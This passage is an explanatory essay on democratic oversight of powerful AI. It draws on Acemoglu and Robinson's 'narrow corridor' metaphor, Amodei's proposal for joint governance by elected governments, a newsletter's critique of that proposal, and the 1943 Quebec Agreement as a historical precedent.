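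In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to control the state. Too strong a state becomes despotic, while one that is too weak leaves people at the mercy of whoever is powerful locally. Free countries stay in the corridor between these outcomes only if state and society grow stronger together.

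Bullock and colleagues think AI that matched skilled people at most mental work could leave the state with too much power or too little. Officials could use it to watch everyone, or companies and armed groups could become too strong for the state to govern. They recommend keeping people in charge of important official decisions, finding new ways for citizens to take part, and using techniques that let officials check a fact without collecting everyone's data.

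The corridor is a metaphor. Nobody can measure its width or say where the United States stands in it, so a legislator can't use it to decide how much power is too much. It does suggest matching each new power with a new check. If a regulator puts inspectors inside AI companies, for example, Congress should have staff who can examine what the regulator does with the inspectors' reports. A government that can withhold all 60 pages about its AI reviews has already gained a good deal of power without such a check.

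### Oversight by several governments

In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei suggested "some kind of joint governance" of AI by democratically elected governments. He said it had always been strange for a private company to build the technology and that he was uncomfortable with that, but he feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a company could. He wasn't sure about handing the technology over to elected governments, and he thought joint governance would take years to arrange.

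Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, replies that Amodei has already made the most important decision for everyone by building the technology. Like Lazar and Pascal, it argues that the public should first decide whether anyone should build such machines. It also points out that he expects joint governance to take years but has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027. It compares him to a hypothetical entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to letting governments have a say in its use.

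The point about timing is hard to answer, since oversight that arrives years after the technology can't affect whether anyone builds it. Amodei has asked for an agency that could block his own company's products, so Obsolete goes too far in concluding that he would never accept a subordinate position. But he can support such an agency and still keep building until it exists.

Some joint oversight by democracies exists. The European Commission enforces the AI Act for 27 countries, including against American companies that sell there, but it knows less about models those companies do not offer in Europe. A closer precedent for Amodei's idea is the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb without the other's consent. They did not tell their legislatures. When members of Congress's Joint Committee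 on Atomic Energy learned of the agreement in 1947, several were furious that a foreign government had held a veto over American weapons.
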